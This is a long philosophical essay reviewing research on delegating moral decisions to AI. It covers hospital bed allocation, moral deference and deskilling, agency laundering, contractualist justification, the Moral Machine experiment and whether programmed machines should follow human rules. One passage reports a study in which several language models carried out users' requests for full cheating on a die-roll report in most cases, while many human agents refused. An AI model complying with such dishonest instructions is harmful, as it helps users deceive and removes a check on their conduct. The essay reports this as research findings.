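Care ethicists focus more on the decider's relationship to the person who depends on her than on the decider's skills. For example, Ruth might have to decide whether her mother, who has dementia, should move to a nursing home. A system with access to her mother's medical records and data on every home in the area might choose better than Ruth would. But Ruth owes her mother attention as well as a good result. She gives it partly by visiting the homes, remembering what her mother used to enjoy and worrying about whether her mother would be lonely. If Ruth uploads the records and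 does whatever the system recommends, her mother might get an excellent room but not that attention.

To take a more everyday example, Semler thinks it would be wrong for her to let another person or a machine choose her partner's birthday present, because choosing it herself is part of what she owes him.

This argument has less force between strangers. Goodwill owes Suarez attention, but she can listen to his fears through an interpreter without deciding who gets the bed. A nurse who sits with him all night may care for him better than anyone, despite having no say in the operating schedule. Care ethics therefore gives Ruth a stronger reason to make her own decision than it gives Goodwill. It could even support delegation in the hospital, if software did the scheduling and doctors spent the time they saved with patients. But if the hospital employed fewer doctors instead, patients would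 probably get less attention than before.

### Taking a moral verdict on trust

Keeping the final decision won't protect Goodwill's judgement if she believes whatever the software tells her about who has the stronger claim. Philosophers call this moral deference. In *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009), Sarah McGrath asked why it seems strange to defer on moral questions when we defer on so many others. Her puzzle concerns people who already know the relevant non-moral facts. Goodwill is deferring only about a fact if she accepts the software's estimate of Suarez's risk, but she is deferring about morality if she has read everything in both files and still relies on the software to tell her whether his missed diagnosis strengthens his claim.

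Alison Hills offered an explanation the same year in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology*. She argued that deference can give people moral knowledge without moral understanding, which is the ability to explain why an act is wrong and apply that explanation to similar cases.

Suppose reliable software correctly tells Goodwill that Suarez should go first. She may know that he should, but she can't explain to Webster's son why his mother has to wait. If the next patient was diagnosed late because he ignored his symptoms, she won't know whether the same conclusion follows. Hills also thinks that acting well, as opposed to merely doing the right thing, requires responding to the reasons that make the act right. Goodwill can't do that if she doesn't know the reasons.

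Full delegation leaves Goodwill with even less, because she needn't find out what the software decided. If the software gives reasons that she can check and apply to new cases, she may come to understand the verdict instead of taking it on trust. This is a good argument for having software advise rather than decide, provided doctors have time to think about the advice.

Sometimes people should defer anyway. A doctor who is exhausted, or who knows that she favours patients who remind her of her father, has good reason to trust a colleague's judgement over her own. David Enoch, in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), argues that the risk to other people can also be a reason to defer. If Goodwill knows that someone else is more reliable and still relies on herself, she is more likely to wrong a patient. Her own moral understanding is worth something, but Suarez shouldn't have to face a greater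 risk for the sake of it.

I think Enoch's argument is decisive when the difference in reliability is large and well established. But Goodwill would need evidence that the software is more reliable about the moral question, not just better at predicting how long patients will survive. That evidence is hard to get when people disagree about the right answer.

### Practice with a machine's help

Delegation might also improve people's moral judgement. A doctor who doesn't spend her morning on routine scheduling can think longer about difficult cases. Semler accepts that people may have better uses for their time than making easy, low-stakes decisions.

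This reply assumes that people will delegate easy decisions and keep hard ones, but Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, found the opposite when they let people delegate a choice between two charities. In their larger study, 17 percent of those who found the choice very easy delegated it, compared with 41 percent of those who found it very difficult. Participants rated the difficulty themselves, so this doesn't prove that difficulty made them delegate. But it suggests that a hospital should decide in advance which decisions its doctors may delegate, rather than leave this to each doctor.

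Software could also train people's judgement. Goodwill might write down her own verdict and reasons before seeing the software's, then look for anything she missed. Trainees could work through hundreds of invented cases, using the software to change one detail at a time and noting whether their verdict changes. Vallor thought technology could improve moral skills as well as erode them, and Formosa and Ryan suggest that video games might help people regain them.

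Zhu and Lazar's checklist results make this a promising use for language models, which have shown more skill at listing considerations than at weighing them. A trainee who copied a model's weighing might acquire its biases. Practice on invented patients may also do little to prepare trainees for disappointing real ones.

### Has anyone measured moral deskilling?

Nobody seems to have measured moral deskilling directly. A study would have to test people's moral judgement, let some of them delegate decisions to AI for months or years, and then test everyone again without it. Researchers would also have to agree on what counts as good judgement, though they could avoid some disputes by testing whether people still notice relevant details and treat similar cases alike.

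The best available evidence comes from other skills, particularly in medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel. They compared 1,443 examinations done without AI, some before the centres introduced it and some after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

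The researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, so changes in patients or workload might explain part of the drop. The study covered only a few months, so it can't show whether the effect lasts. Spotting a growth is also quite different from weighing two people's claims. It is closest to moral perception, such as noticing the significance of Suarez's prescription, so the study provides little evidence about whether people forget how to weigh what they notice.

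If the comparison holds, it creates a problem for the compromise in which software only advises. The AI only pointed things out to the Polish doctors, who made the decisions themselves, yet they may still have become worse at working without it. Goodwill might therefore need regular practice without the software even if she always has the final say.

### Using machines to avoid blame

Researchers know more about how people behave at the moment they delegate. Semler discusses "agency laundering", in which people use technology to distance themselves from a decision and then cite the technology's complexity to avoid responsibility. Doing this often would reflect badly on a delegator's character, and it would be worse if the delegator did escape responsibility.

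In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) tested whether delegating a task to a machine rather than a person changes how the delegator is rewarded or punished. They had 149 people at a German university solve ten logic puzzles. Each participant then chose whether a third person's bonus would depend on the participant's own answers or on an agent's. For 76 participants the agent was another participant, and for 73 it was an algorithm that the researchers had programmed to perform equally well. The third person could raise or lower the participant's pay by up to €4, choosing a separate amount for each possible outcome.

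When an answer was wrong, deciders who had relied on themselves received an average reward of €0.85, and those who had delegated to the machine received €1.30. In the group with human agents, the averages were €0.73 and €0.83, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. Successful deciders earned about the same whether or not they had delegated. Delegating to a machine therefore seemed to protect people from blame without reducing the credit they got for success.

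The evidence for this is fairly weak. The difference in the machine group only just reached significance (p = 0.041), and a significant effect in one group but not the other doesn't establish that the groups differ. Feier and colleagues describe their deciders as ridding themselves of guilt, but they measured how other people treated the deciders, not how guilty anyone felt. The deciders also didn't exploit the advantage much. In the machine group 56 percent delegated, compared with 46 percent in the human group, and the difference was not significant.

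In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman gave each participant a financial stake by asking them to divide $10 between themselves and a recipient. Participants could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code, although this made the experiment take much longer. About 35 percent did so anyway, and they gave significantly less money. For comparison, other participants could use an ordinary computer program that did the same job without seeming like an agent.

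Participants chose whether to involve ChatGPT, and Tontrup and Sprigman found that those who cared more about others, and who would normally give more, were more likely to involve it. This suggests that ChatGPT didn't simply attract selfish people. Their explanation is that people who care more about others find it harder to be selfish and so benefit more from sharing the responsibility. Being conscientious may therefore not protect doctors from the effects of delegating.

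### Asking a machine to cheat

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, found that the way people instruct a machine makes a large difference. In their first study, 597 participants privately observed ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could make money by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others wrote explicit rules for a machine, chose the data to train it on, or set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The approximate shares who behaved honestly were:

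| How participants reported the rolls | Honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | 95% |
| Wrote explicit rules for a machine | 75% |
| Chose training data | 50% |
| Set a goal on the dial | 15% |

A second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, produced very similar figures. Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions make cheating easier because people don't have to say exactly what they want. Someone who sets the dial to profit, for example, doesn't have to tell the machine to lie. The dial might also have made profit look like a legitimate goal, but the results were much the same when the researchers changed its labels.

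A hospital manager who would never write "put uninsured patients last" might still tell the bed-allocation software to maximise revenue. Uninsured patients could still end up last, and he could tell himself he had never asked for that. Requiring managers to write explicit rules would make this self-deception harder but, given the 75 percent figure, probably wouldn't prevent all dishonesty.

In another study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. They asked for some cheating about a quarter of the time, with no clear evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans. But when people asked for full cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 percent of the time and Llama 3.3 79 percent, while many of the human agents refused, even though they were paid to follow instructions.

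These models are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions was the most effective safeguard, but it usually didn't eliminate cheating. A human assistant who refuses a bad instruction can make a manager reconsider it, and he loses that check on his own character if his software always obeys.

### Choosing which children to help

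Hüholt and Szech came closest to testing the delegation of a moral decision. In their two studies, 5,639 participants could choose between donations to two charities. By default, $5 would go towards a mosquito net for one child, but participants could switch to a $7 donation that would provide vitamin A for seven children. The researchers made the donations for one participant in ten.

Before choosing, participants could delegate the decision, some only to an AI and others only to another participant. Nobody who delegated would learn the result. The first study had 800 participants, mostly students. The second used representative samples from Germany and the United States, and made the choice hypothetical for some people.

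| Group | Delegated to AI | Delegated to a person |
|---|---|---|
| First study | 17.0% | 6.8% |
| Second study, all | 27.8% | 18.3% |
| Second study, real donation | 29.7% | 15.9% |
| Second study, hypothetical donation | 25.9% | 20.7% |

In the first study, 44 percent of those who delegated to the AI said it would make a better decision, although the researchers had told them almost nothing about it. Of those who delegated to a person, 44 percent said they wanted to hand over responsibility, compared with 19 percent of those who delegated to the AI. Only about 27 people delegated to a person, so this comparison is rough.

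This seems to suggest that people chose the AI because they trusted it, not to escape responsibility, but Hüholt and Szech suspect that the trust was partly self-serving. In the second study, people who could delegate to an AI rated its moral abilities at 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. People who could delegate only to a human rated AI at 2.47 in both cases. Because people were assigned to groups at random, Hüholt and Szech infer that the burden of a real decision led some of them to think better of the AI because this helped justify using it.

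The effect is small, and it has other possible explanations. Real stakes may have made people think more carefully about whether an AI could help. The choice also involves numbers, one child for $5 or seven for $7, and somebody could sincerely believe that a machine would handle them better. People who delegated reported feeling less responsible, by about 0.76 points on a five-point scale and by a further 0.24 if they delegated to the AI. But perhaps those who already felt less responsible were more willing to delegate.

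### Why people both dislike and use moral machines

Hüholt and Szech cite Bigman and Gray (2018), who found that people dislike having machines make moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. This aversion persisted even when the machine's decision turned out well, apparently because people thought machines lacked the full capacity to think and feel.

The findings may differ because people's preferences depend on their role. Most people in the earlier studies judged machines as observers, whereas participants in the charity experiment faced a difficult decision themselves. Hüholt and Szech cite a study by Freisinger and Schneider (2024) about a fictional layoff. Some of the people making the decision were attracted to AI mainly because it relieved them of responsibility, while the employees affected preferred a human.

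Being the decider can't fully explain the newer result, because participants in an experiment by Gogoll and Uhl (2018) were also deciders, and they were reluctant to let a machine perform tasks that affected other people's pay. People may have become more comfortable with AI since then, especially after ChatGPT arrived, but the tasks also differed, so it is hard to know how much attitudes have changed. Real stakes don't fully explain the newer result either, because people preferred the AI even when the donation was hypothetical.

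The findings also conflict less than they seem to, because the studies offered different alternatives to the AI. Hüholt and Szech compared an AI with a randomly chosen participant, and someone can prefer an AI to a stranger while preferring an experienced doctor to both. More than 70 percent of the people who could delegate to the AI still made the decision themselves.

If role does explain much of the difference, a hospital can't take its doctors' enthusiasm for the software as a sign that patients will accept it. Goodwill may be most eager to delegate the decisions that Webster and Suarez most want her to make herself.

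## Whether the people affected could accept the delegation

If patients want Goodwill to decide and she would rather leave it to the software, the hospital could poll the patients and do what most of them prefer. Contractualists would find the poll informative but not decisive. Scanlon's test is whether somebody *could* reasonably reject the principle behind a decision, not whether anybody does. A patient might dislike the software for a bad reason, or put up with it despite having a good reason to object.

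### What makes a rejection reasonable

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that people may object to a principle only on their own behalf, so many small complaints can't add up to outweigh one large one. They must also compare their burden with the burdens other people would bear under the alternatives. If a principle means a week's delay for Webster and someone else would die under every alternative, she can't reasonably reject it.

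People may also object to *how* a principle burdens them. Allocating hospital beds by race might leave no more patients without a bed than a lottery would, but those who missed out could object that the hospital had treated their race as a reason to deny them one. Objections must appeal to what people in a given position generally have reason to want, not to one person's unusual tastes.

One possible principle is that public hospitals may let an AI system settle disputes over beds if it makes fewer mistakes than their doctors. We can assume for now that everyone agrees on what counts as a mistake.

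### Complaints about an accurate machine

In the invented example of 10,000 disputes, the doctors make 600 errors and a machine that works properly makes 200. If their errors are independent, about 12 patients lose out either way, 188 lose out only if the machine decides, and 588 lose out only if the doctors do.

Each of the 188 can say that a doctor would have given her the bed. This is a serious complaint, but each of the 588 could make the same complaint against keeping the doctors. Since nobody may add complaints together, neither side's complaints seem to outweigh the other's.

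Contractualists face the same puzzle when a lifeguard can save either five swimmers on one rock or a single swimmer on another. Some would toss a coin. Others think each of the five could object that a coin toss treats her as if she weren't there. They argue that the single swimmer's claim cancels out the claim of one of the five, which leaves four claims unanswered. By this reasoning, the machine's 188 victims cancel out 188 of the doctors' victims, and the remaining 400 are a decisive reason to choose the machine. Critics doubt that this argument works.

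A simpler defence is to justify the principle *ex ante*, before anyone knows who will lose. If the machine cuts every patient's risk of a wrong decision from 6 to 2 percent, each has a reason to accept it. But an average of 2 percent doesn't guarantee that every patient's risk falls. Suppose one dispute in seven involves a patient with limited English, and the machine errs in 8 percent of those disputes and 1 percent of the others. Its overall error rate is still 2 percent, but Suarez's risk has risen from 6 to 8 percent.

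The other patients could reply that going back to doctors would raise their risk by five points, while the machine raises Suarez's by only two. But Suarez can suggest a third arrangement, in which doctors settle disputes involving patients with limited English and the machine settles the rest. Nobody would be worse off than under either of the other arrangements, and the overall error rate would fall to about 1.7 percent. He can therefore reasonably reject a principle that considers only average accuracy.

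Some patients might object to having a machine decide, even when it decides correctly, because no human considered their claim. That is a real burden, but probably a smaller one than having a cancer spread because a doctor made a mistake, so the objection is weak if the machine is much more accurate than doctors. The objection is stronger when the hospital could easily meet it, for instance by explaining decisions and letting patients correct their records.

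*What Can Agents Reasonably Endorse?* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) describes how schools in Houston dismissed teachers based solely on scores from a proprietary algorithm. The schools refused to correct clerical errors because rerunning the analysis would cost money and change every other teacher's score. A teacher can reasonably reject this arrangement, however accurate the scores are on average, because the cost of a correction is small compared with the loss of a career.

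Rubel and his co-authors, using a test similar to Scanlon's, ask whether each person subject to a system could reasonably endorse the principles behind it. They consider how reliable the system is, whether people are responsible for what it measures, how high the stakes are, and who bears the burden. Washington, DC, failed on all four counts when it dismissed the lowest-scoring 2 percent of its teachers in 2010 and the lowest 5 percent in 2011. The scores depended heavily on pupils' test results, but the American Statistical Association says that most studies attribute only 1 to 14 percent of the variation in such results to teachers. Teachers in poor districts were being held responsible for the effects of their pupils' poverty. Rubel and his co-authors add that teachers might have accepted the same flawed scores as private feedback.

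### Unjust even when accurate

In *Proceed with Caution*, Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021) argue that even accurate algorithms can be unjust because of how they reach their decisions. They start from the maxim that a fair procedure treats like cases alike, and apply it to a lender whose software correctly predicts who will fail to repay a mortgage.

One applicant is a single mother with gaps in her employment because she couldn't find affordable childcare. Two others are a couple from a redlined district, where lenders long refused loans on racial grounds. A fourth applicant is just as likely to default but hasn't faced comparable injustice. The software rejects all four. It appears to treat like cases alike only because it ignores the injustice that explains why three of them are high-risk.

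Removing race from the data doesn't solve this, because other information can stand in for race. Even a neighbourhood's average temperature can, since redlined districts tend to be hotter, with more paving and fewer trees. Removing race also makes it harder for the lender to see how much injustice has affected the predictions.

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach therefore want a human to deliberate before acting on a prediction. The lender should ask whether a different interest rate would help and how badly a refusal would hurt this applicant, and should give her the benefit of the doubt when it isn't clear how much injustice has held her back. Someone who decides how to treat an applicant based only on the software's output commits what they call doxastic negligence, even if the decision turns out to be right. They argue that this caution need not stop lenders from making decisions, because lenders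 can act provisionally, for example by approving more loans to disadvantaged applicants and revising the policy later.

The argument shows that accurate predictions don't guarantee a fair procedure. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach also claim that only humans can supply what is missing, which is less clear. They were writing about systems that predict a single outcome. A language model could take into account a written report that a doctor had dismissed Suarez's symptoms, if somebody had specified how much past mistreatment should matter. A human loan officer who applied a credit formula mechanically would also treat the four applicants alike.

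People disagree about how far a lender or a hospital should make up for injustices it didn't cause. Whoever builds an answer into the software decides the question for every applicant or patient.

### One weighting for everyone

Suppose 60 percent of doctors would favour patients like Suarez and 40 percent would favour patients like Webster. In 1,000 similar disputes, individual doctors would give the bed to patients like Webster about 400 times. If every hospital used the same software and it followed the majority view, those patients would never get the bed.

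Variation between doctors isn't obviously better. Webster could fairly complain that her operation depended on who was working that night, and one rule is easier to inspect and change than the habits of a thousand doctors. But a doctor's opinion affects only their own patients, whereas a company that sets the weighting for every hospital is doing something closer to making law.

Delegation is therefore a question of authority as well as accuracy. Both weightings may be reasonable, so proving that the software applies one reliably doesn't prove that a company is entitled to impose it. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* similarly separates legitimacy, which is whether it is fair to use a system at all, from how the system treats different groups.

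### Asking the person concerned

One answer is to let each person choose. For example, a hospice might use software to decide how to balance pain relief against a patient's wish to stay alert for her family. Suppose the hospice tells one patient, Nadia, how the software works and offers her a doctor's decision instead, with no delay or extra cost. If she chooses the software, she can't later complain that a machine decided, but she could still complain if the hospice had misled her about the software's error rate.

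Scanlon thinks choice matters here because people have reason to want what happens to them to depend on how they respond to their options. On his account, having a good opportunity to choose can be enough, even if the person never consciously chooses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who forgets to collect his theatre tickets and has to accept missing the play. A hospice shouldn't rely on this reasoning too readily, because a dying patient who ignores a leaflet may never have had a good opportunity to refuse.

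The hospice also shouldn't hide the software, even if hiding it would produce better results. The encyclopedia discusses a city that has to remove hazardous waste. Public warnings would attract a few reckless people, so fewer would be hurt if officials removed the waste in secret. Contractualists still favour the warnings, because people have reason to object when officials withhold information on the grounds that the public can't handle it. For the same reason, a hospital can't justify secrecy by predicting that informed patients would make too many mistaken appeals.

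A court might use software to decide whether Daniel, who is accused of assault, must stay in jail until his trial. He has no right to opt out. Defendants don't consent to human judges either, so his lack of consent isn't an objection to software in particular, but it does mean the court must justify the procedure to him in some other way.

An essay from the Prindle Institute (2026) suggests why the people affected could find the delegation difficult to accept. It draws on Rawls's idea that treating people as free means treating them as sources of claims in their own right, and argues that a system that governs by prediction rather than justification may fail to do this. If a prosecutor says that Daniel threatened a witness, Daniel can deny it or explain what happened, but he can do little about a statistical link between reoffending and having parents who separated early. The questionnaire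 for COMPAS, the program used in the *Loomis* case, asks defendants how old they were when their parents separated.

So Daniel should at least know what counted against him and be able to dispute both the facts and their relevance. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) likewise connects the right to an explanation in EU law with the value of being able to contest a decision.

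### Voting and public reasons

An elected government might authorise the system where individuals can't opt out, or where their choices would conflict, as Webster's and Suarez's might. A health minister could publish the proposed weighting, consult on it and ask parliament to approve it. Patients who disagreed with the result would at least have had a say through their representatives, which a software company can't offer them.

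But voters can authorise only what they know about. If the weighting is hidden in a trained model that the company updates every month, parliament has approved a version that hospitals may no longer use. A majority could also approve a weighting that mistreats a minority, so a vote doesn't remove the need for a justification that the minority could accept.

In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, Binns (2017) asks what such a justification could appeal to. He imagines a bank that explains why its software refused a loan, and a customer who rejects the explanation. Holding the bank to account is only a formality if its own standards always prevail, but if the customer's always do, anyone with unusual standards can object to even the most accurate and responsible system.

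Binns's solution is public reason, the idea that rules should rest on principles that all reasonable people can accept despite their different outlooks. A rental agency couldn't defend software that had learned to turn away tenants because of their religion. An operator who could say only that a neural network had produced the result might automatically fail this standard. Under public reason, tenants who used to benefit from religious favouritism also can't object when the software stops favouring them.

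This rules out many bad justifications, but sometimes more than one good justification remains. People of any religion or none can understand why a son's presence or a careless diagnosis might matter, but somebody still has to decide how much each should count.

### The Moral Machine experiment

In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) studied public opinion on a similar problem, using an online game about a self-driving car that can't avoid killing someone. In one scenario, the brakes fail. If the car stays on course, it kills three elderly people who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, its three passengers die, including a boy.

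Each session had 13 such accidents. The accidents differed in nine factors, including the number of people, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing legally. Over 2.3 million people from 233 countries and territories played the game, making almost 40 million decisions.

The strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than old ones. Awad and his co-authors then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters:

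| Cluster | Where | How its preferences differed |
|---|---|---|
| Western | Broadly North America, Europe and Commonwealth countries | More likely to strongly prefer saving the many |
| Eastern | Broadly Asia | Weaker preference for the young |
| Southern | Broadly Central and South America, and territories once under French leadership | Stronger preference for the young, women and the physically fit |

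In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (2021), Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane explain why policymakers shouldn't simply adopt these preferences. Policymakers would first have to choose between global and local opinion. In the Eastern cluster, for instance, the preference for the young was weaker than the preference for people who obeyed the law.

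A more basic problem is that a popular preference can be wrong. The game didn't include ethnicity, but smaller studies have found that some people discriminate by race in such dilemmas. Nobody should program a car to do that, however many people want it. The game's respondents did prefer to save people of high social status, and a homeless man could reasonably reject a principle that put this preference into practice, even if most people supported it.

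People's answers also depend on the options they are given. The game offered only staying on course or swerving, but *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* cites a survey in which people preferred the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop by default, whether or not this produced the most well-being. Visitors chose to play the game, so its 40 million decisions aren't a representative poll.

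Letting owners choose their own settings wouldn't help either. In earlier research that Savulescu and his co-authors cite, people wanted other drivers to accept a risk that they wouldn't accept themselves. Of the participants, 76 percent said they would prefer cars to save the most lives. But on a 100-point scale of willingness to buy, a car that protected the owner and their family scored 50, and one that would sacrifice them scored 19.

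Awad and his co-authors noted that in 2017 a German ethics commission had ruled out distinctions based on age, contrary to the strong preference for saving the young in their results. They argued that a government that takes the commission's position should be ready to explain it when a car kills a child, but they never claimed that governments should follow the results automatically.

The philosopher John Harris went further and called the research useless. Savulescu and his co-authors reply that ethical theories also give conflicting answers and rely on the intuitions of moral philosophers, who are a small and unusual group. They propose a collective form of reflective equilibrium, in which public attitudes are one input to the deliberation. Public opinion would count for more where reasonable people disagree. A survey might therefore carry some weight on whether waiting time should affect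 a patient's priority, but it would carry none on whether her ethnicity should.

This is better than a tally, but it gives some power back to whoever runs the deliberation, since they decide which attitudes are prejudices. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, which reanalysed part of the Moral Machine data, left out social status and gender because the ethical theories it considered don't distinguish between people on those grounds. That choice is defensible, but the public didn't make it.

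### Letting the machine imagine an agreement

Some recent proposals would have the AI system work out what people could agree to. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that a language model decide a case either by following a simple moral rule or by simulating what rational bargainers would agree to under ideal conditions. The model estimates how much computing each method would take and picks the one that better balances computing against accuracy. In a hospital, it might apply a rule about waiting times to most patients and simulate a bargain for unusual cases.

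*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) uses Scanlon's theory directly in a framework intended for social robots and chatbots. The machine considers an action from each person's standpoint and checks whether anyone has sufficient reason to reject the principle behind it. It does this by "virtual bargaining", which the paper describes as closely mirroring Scanlon's test.

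However, the terms people would agree to in a bargain can differ from those that could be justified to each of them. In the tradition of Thomas Hobbes, people bargain for their own advantage, and someone with little to offer may have to accept poor terms. Suarez had no insurance or paid sick leave, so a simulation that started from his actual bargaining position might leave him worse off than a principle he couldn't reasonably reject. Simulating ideal conditions could correct for this, but the developers would then have to decide what counts as ideal.

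Because Scanlon's test concerns what people *could* reject, a good simulation might provide evidence that a principle is justified. It can't provide the authority of a vote or of consent, because simulating Suarez's agreement doesn't mean he has agreed. He might also have an objection that nobody wrote in his file. A health authority could use such a model to draft the objections that different patients might raise, then ask real patients what was missing before putting the weighting to a vote. It should take particular care to ask patients with limited English, who may have had few chances to put their objections on record.

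## Whether a machine should follow the rules that bind a human

Even if patients and voters agree that software may allocate hospital beds, its developers still have to decide what it should do in each kind of case. The obvious method is to program the software to do what Goodwill ought to do. This relies on the Reduction to Acts Thesis, which Karhu and Francis reject. In its exact form, the thesis compares the machine with an impartial human in the same situation. Two acts count as the same if they have the same morally relevant effects, so it doesn't matter that Goodwill would pick up a phone and the software would update a database.

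A natural argument for the thesis runs:

1. We ought to program machines to do what they ought to do.
2. What anyone ought to do depends on the morally relevant effects of the options.
3. When a human and a machine face the same situation, their options have the same effects.
4. So we ought to program machines to do what a human ought to do.

The argument assumes that machines ought to do things, but Karhu and Francis deny that today's systems have obligations. There may be a weaker sense of "ought" that applies to machines. Judith Jarvis Thomson suggested that a toaster ought to toast bread, because one that didn't would be defective. But in this sense an autonomous weapon ought to fire whenever an authorised soldier sends it a valid order, even if the target is an innocent civilian. A human plainly ought not to fire at the civilian, so this weaker sense of "ought" can't support the argument's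 conclusion.

This argument for the thesis fails, but the thesis could still be true. That would be very convenient, because developers could convert what philosophers already say about human acts into code.

### Programming creates a disposition

An engineer who programs a car to brake hard for pedestrians gives it a disposition to brake, but doesn't make it brake on any particular occasion. The car might have several pedestrians in its path, or none. Karhu and Francis think that the ethics of programming is therefore closer to the ethics of acquiring a disposition than to the ethics of acting, and that the two can differ.

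Derek Parfit made a similar point about rationality. If other people can see our dispositions, we may be better off with a disposition to do things that are bad for us. Someone known to ignore threats, even when doing so harms her, will receive few threats. It can be rational for her to become like this, even though ignoring a particular threat might be irrational.

In Karhu and Francis's example, a police department fifty years from now replaces its hostage negotiators with robots. It programs them to respond to any kidnapping with immediate lethal force, which will kill both the hostages and the kidnappers, and it tells the public. Would-be kidnappers know they would almost certainly die, so probably nobody takes hostages. The department may well be permitted to program the robots this way. But if somebody did take hostages, it would be wrong for a human operator to direct a robot to kill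 them all. If both judgements are correct, the Reduction to Acts Thesis is false.

The example requires extremely effective deterrence. If negotiators currently save nine hostages in ten, the robots will save lives only if they prevent more than nine kidnappings in ten, and some kidnappers will be desperate or won't have heard the announcement. Karhu and Francis also discuss a machine that would destroy the world in response to a nuclear attack, stipulating that rival states are certain to behave rationally and that nothing can go wrong. No real police department or army could rely on those assumptions, but a counterexample to a general thesis doesn't have to be realistic.

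Public knowledge of a machine's rules can also make it wrong to program the machine to do what a human may do. Goodwill might reasonably move a patient up the list because his surgeon reports that he is in severe pain. If surgeons knew that the software always did this, they would have a standing reason to exaggerate their patients' pain.

### Rare cases and large fleets

Programmers also have less information than someone who acts on the spot. For example, they don't know whether a given situation will ever arise. Purves and Jenkins, who objected that autonomous weapons can't act for the right reasons, co-wrote a 2017 chapter with Talbot arguing that this ignorance can justify programming a robot to do the wrong thing. The chapter starts from the premise that robots are not really moral agents, according to *Robot Ethics 2.0*, a review of the book in The Philosophers' Magazine.

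One argument concerns how moral reasons weaken as an outcome becomes less likely. Many people think it would be wrong to kill one person to cure any number of headaches. But it may be permissible to impose a 0.01 percent chance of death on someone for a 0.01 percent chance of curing a billion headaches. The reason to provide a benefit weakens in proportion to the benefit's probability, but the constraint against harming might weaken faster. If so, a programmer could ignore the constraint in situations that a self-driving car will very rarely encounter.

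Karhu and Francis doubt that reasons against harming and reasons for helping differ in this way. They also point out that car companies don't program one car. If each car has a 0.01 percent chance of getting into a certain kind of collision, the chance that none of 100,000 cars will do so is:

0.9999<sup>100,000</sup> ≈ 0.000045, or about 0.0045 percent

The company should expect about ten such collisions. It can't excuse its program by saying that the situation will probably never arise.

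Talbot and his co-authors could answer that the risk to each pedestrian is still tiny, however many cars the company sells. This is a different argument, because it depends on each person's chance of being harmed, not on whether anyone will be. Karhu and Francis's main argument is of this kind.

### The Medical Robot

Three unconscious patients, Ali (blood type A), Bianca (B) and Annabelle (AB), have the same rare disease. It will soon reach stage A, B or AB, each equally likely, and the stage will be the same in all three patients. Each stage is harmless to the patient with the matching blood type and kills the other two. A drug would instead kill the matching patient and cure the other two. A medical robot can give the drug to all three or to none.

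| Stage | Who dies without the drug | Who dies with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| A | Bianca and Annabelle | Ali |
| B | Ali and Annabelle | Bianca |
| AB | Ali and Bianca | Annabelle |

The drug reduces each patient's chance of death from 2/3 to 1/3, because each patient dies in two of the three stages without it and in only one with it.

Karhu and Francis compare several versions of the case. In Case One, a human is directing the robot and knows which stage the disease has reached, for example stage A. Giving the drug would save the other two but kill Ali, who is in no danger. Most people think giving it would be wrong. Philippa Foot and Thomson made a similar judgement about a machine that releases a gas to save five patients but sends lethal fumes into a healthy person's room.

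In Case Two, the disease has reached one of the stages, but the operator doesn't know which and must decide immediately. In Case Three, the disease hasn't progressed yet, and somebody must irreversibly program the robot to either give or withhold the drug when it does. In both cases, the drug halves every patient's risk of death, so it is in everyone's interest ex ante. Karhu and Francis conclude that programming the robot to give the drug is permissible in Case Three, although a human may not give it in Case One. The Reduction to Acts Thesis therefore fails even when the program has no effect on anyone else's behaviour.

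One might object that the programmer knows the drug will kill a healthy person, but not which one. Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve's Principle of Full Information makes this objection more precise. Under this principle, if you know that you would be right to prefer one option to another whatever the facts turn out to be, you should prefer it now. So if it would be right to withhold the drug at stages A, B and AB, it is right to withhold it before knowing the stage, even though withholding it doubles everyone's risk of death.

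Karhu and Francis argue that the Principle of Full Information, though it looks hard to deny, leads to absurd results when combined with other common moral views. Many people think we should prevent one death rather than any number of headaches. Delivering aspirin adds to traffic, which is bound to kill a few people. Anyone who knew exactly who would die would have to prefer stopping non-essential deliveries. The principle then implies that we should stop them now, which hardly anybody believes.

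A defender of the principle could give up the claim about headaches instead. But Karhu and Francis also give a direct argument, using a Case Four with three drugs rather than one. Each drug affects only one patient, and the operator again doesn't know the stage.

1. Ali's drug cuts his risk of death from 2/3 to 1/3 and affects nobody else.
2. If the drug kills him, the operator will have killed him and not merely let him die. But this doesn't make it wrong to give him the drug, just as it wouldn't be wrong to operate on an unconscious patient with a 2/3 chance of dying from cancer and a 1/3 chance of dying from surgery.
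3. So the operator may give Ali his drug.
4. The same is true of Bianca and Annabelle, whether or not the others have had their drugs.
5. So the operator may give all three drugs, which is equivalent to giving the single drug in Case Two.

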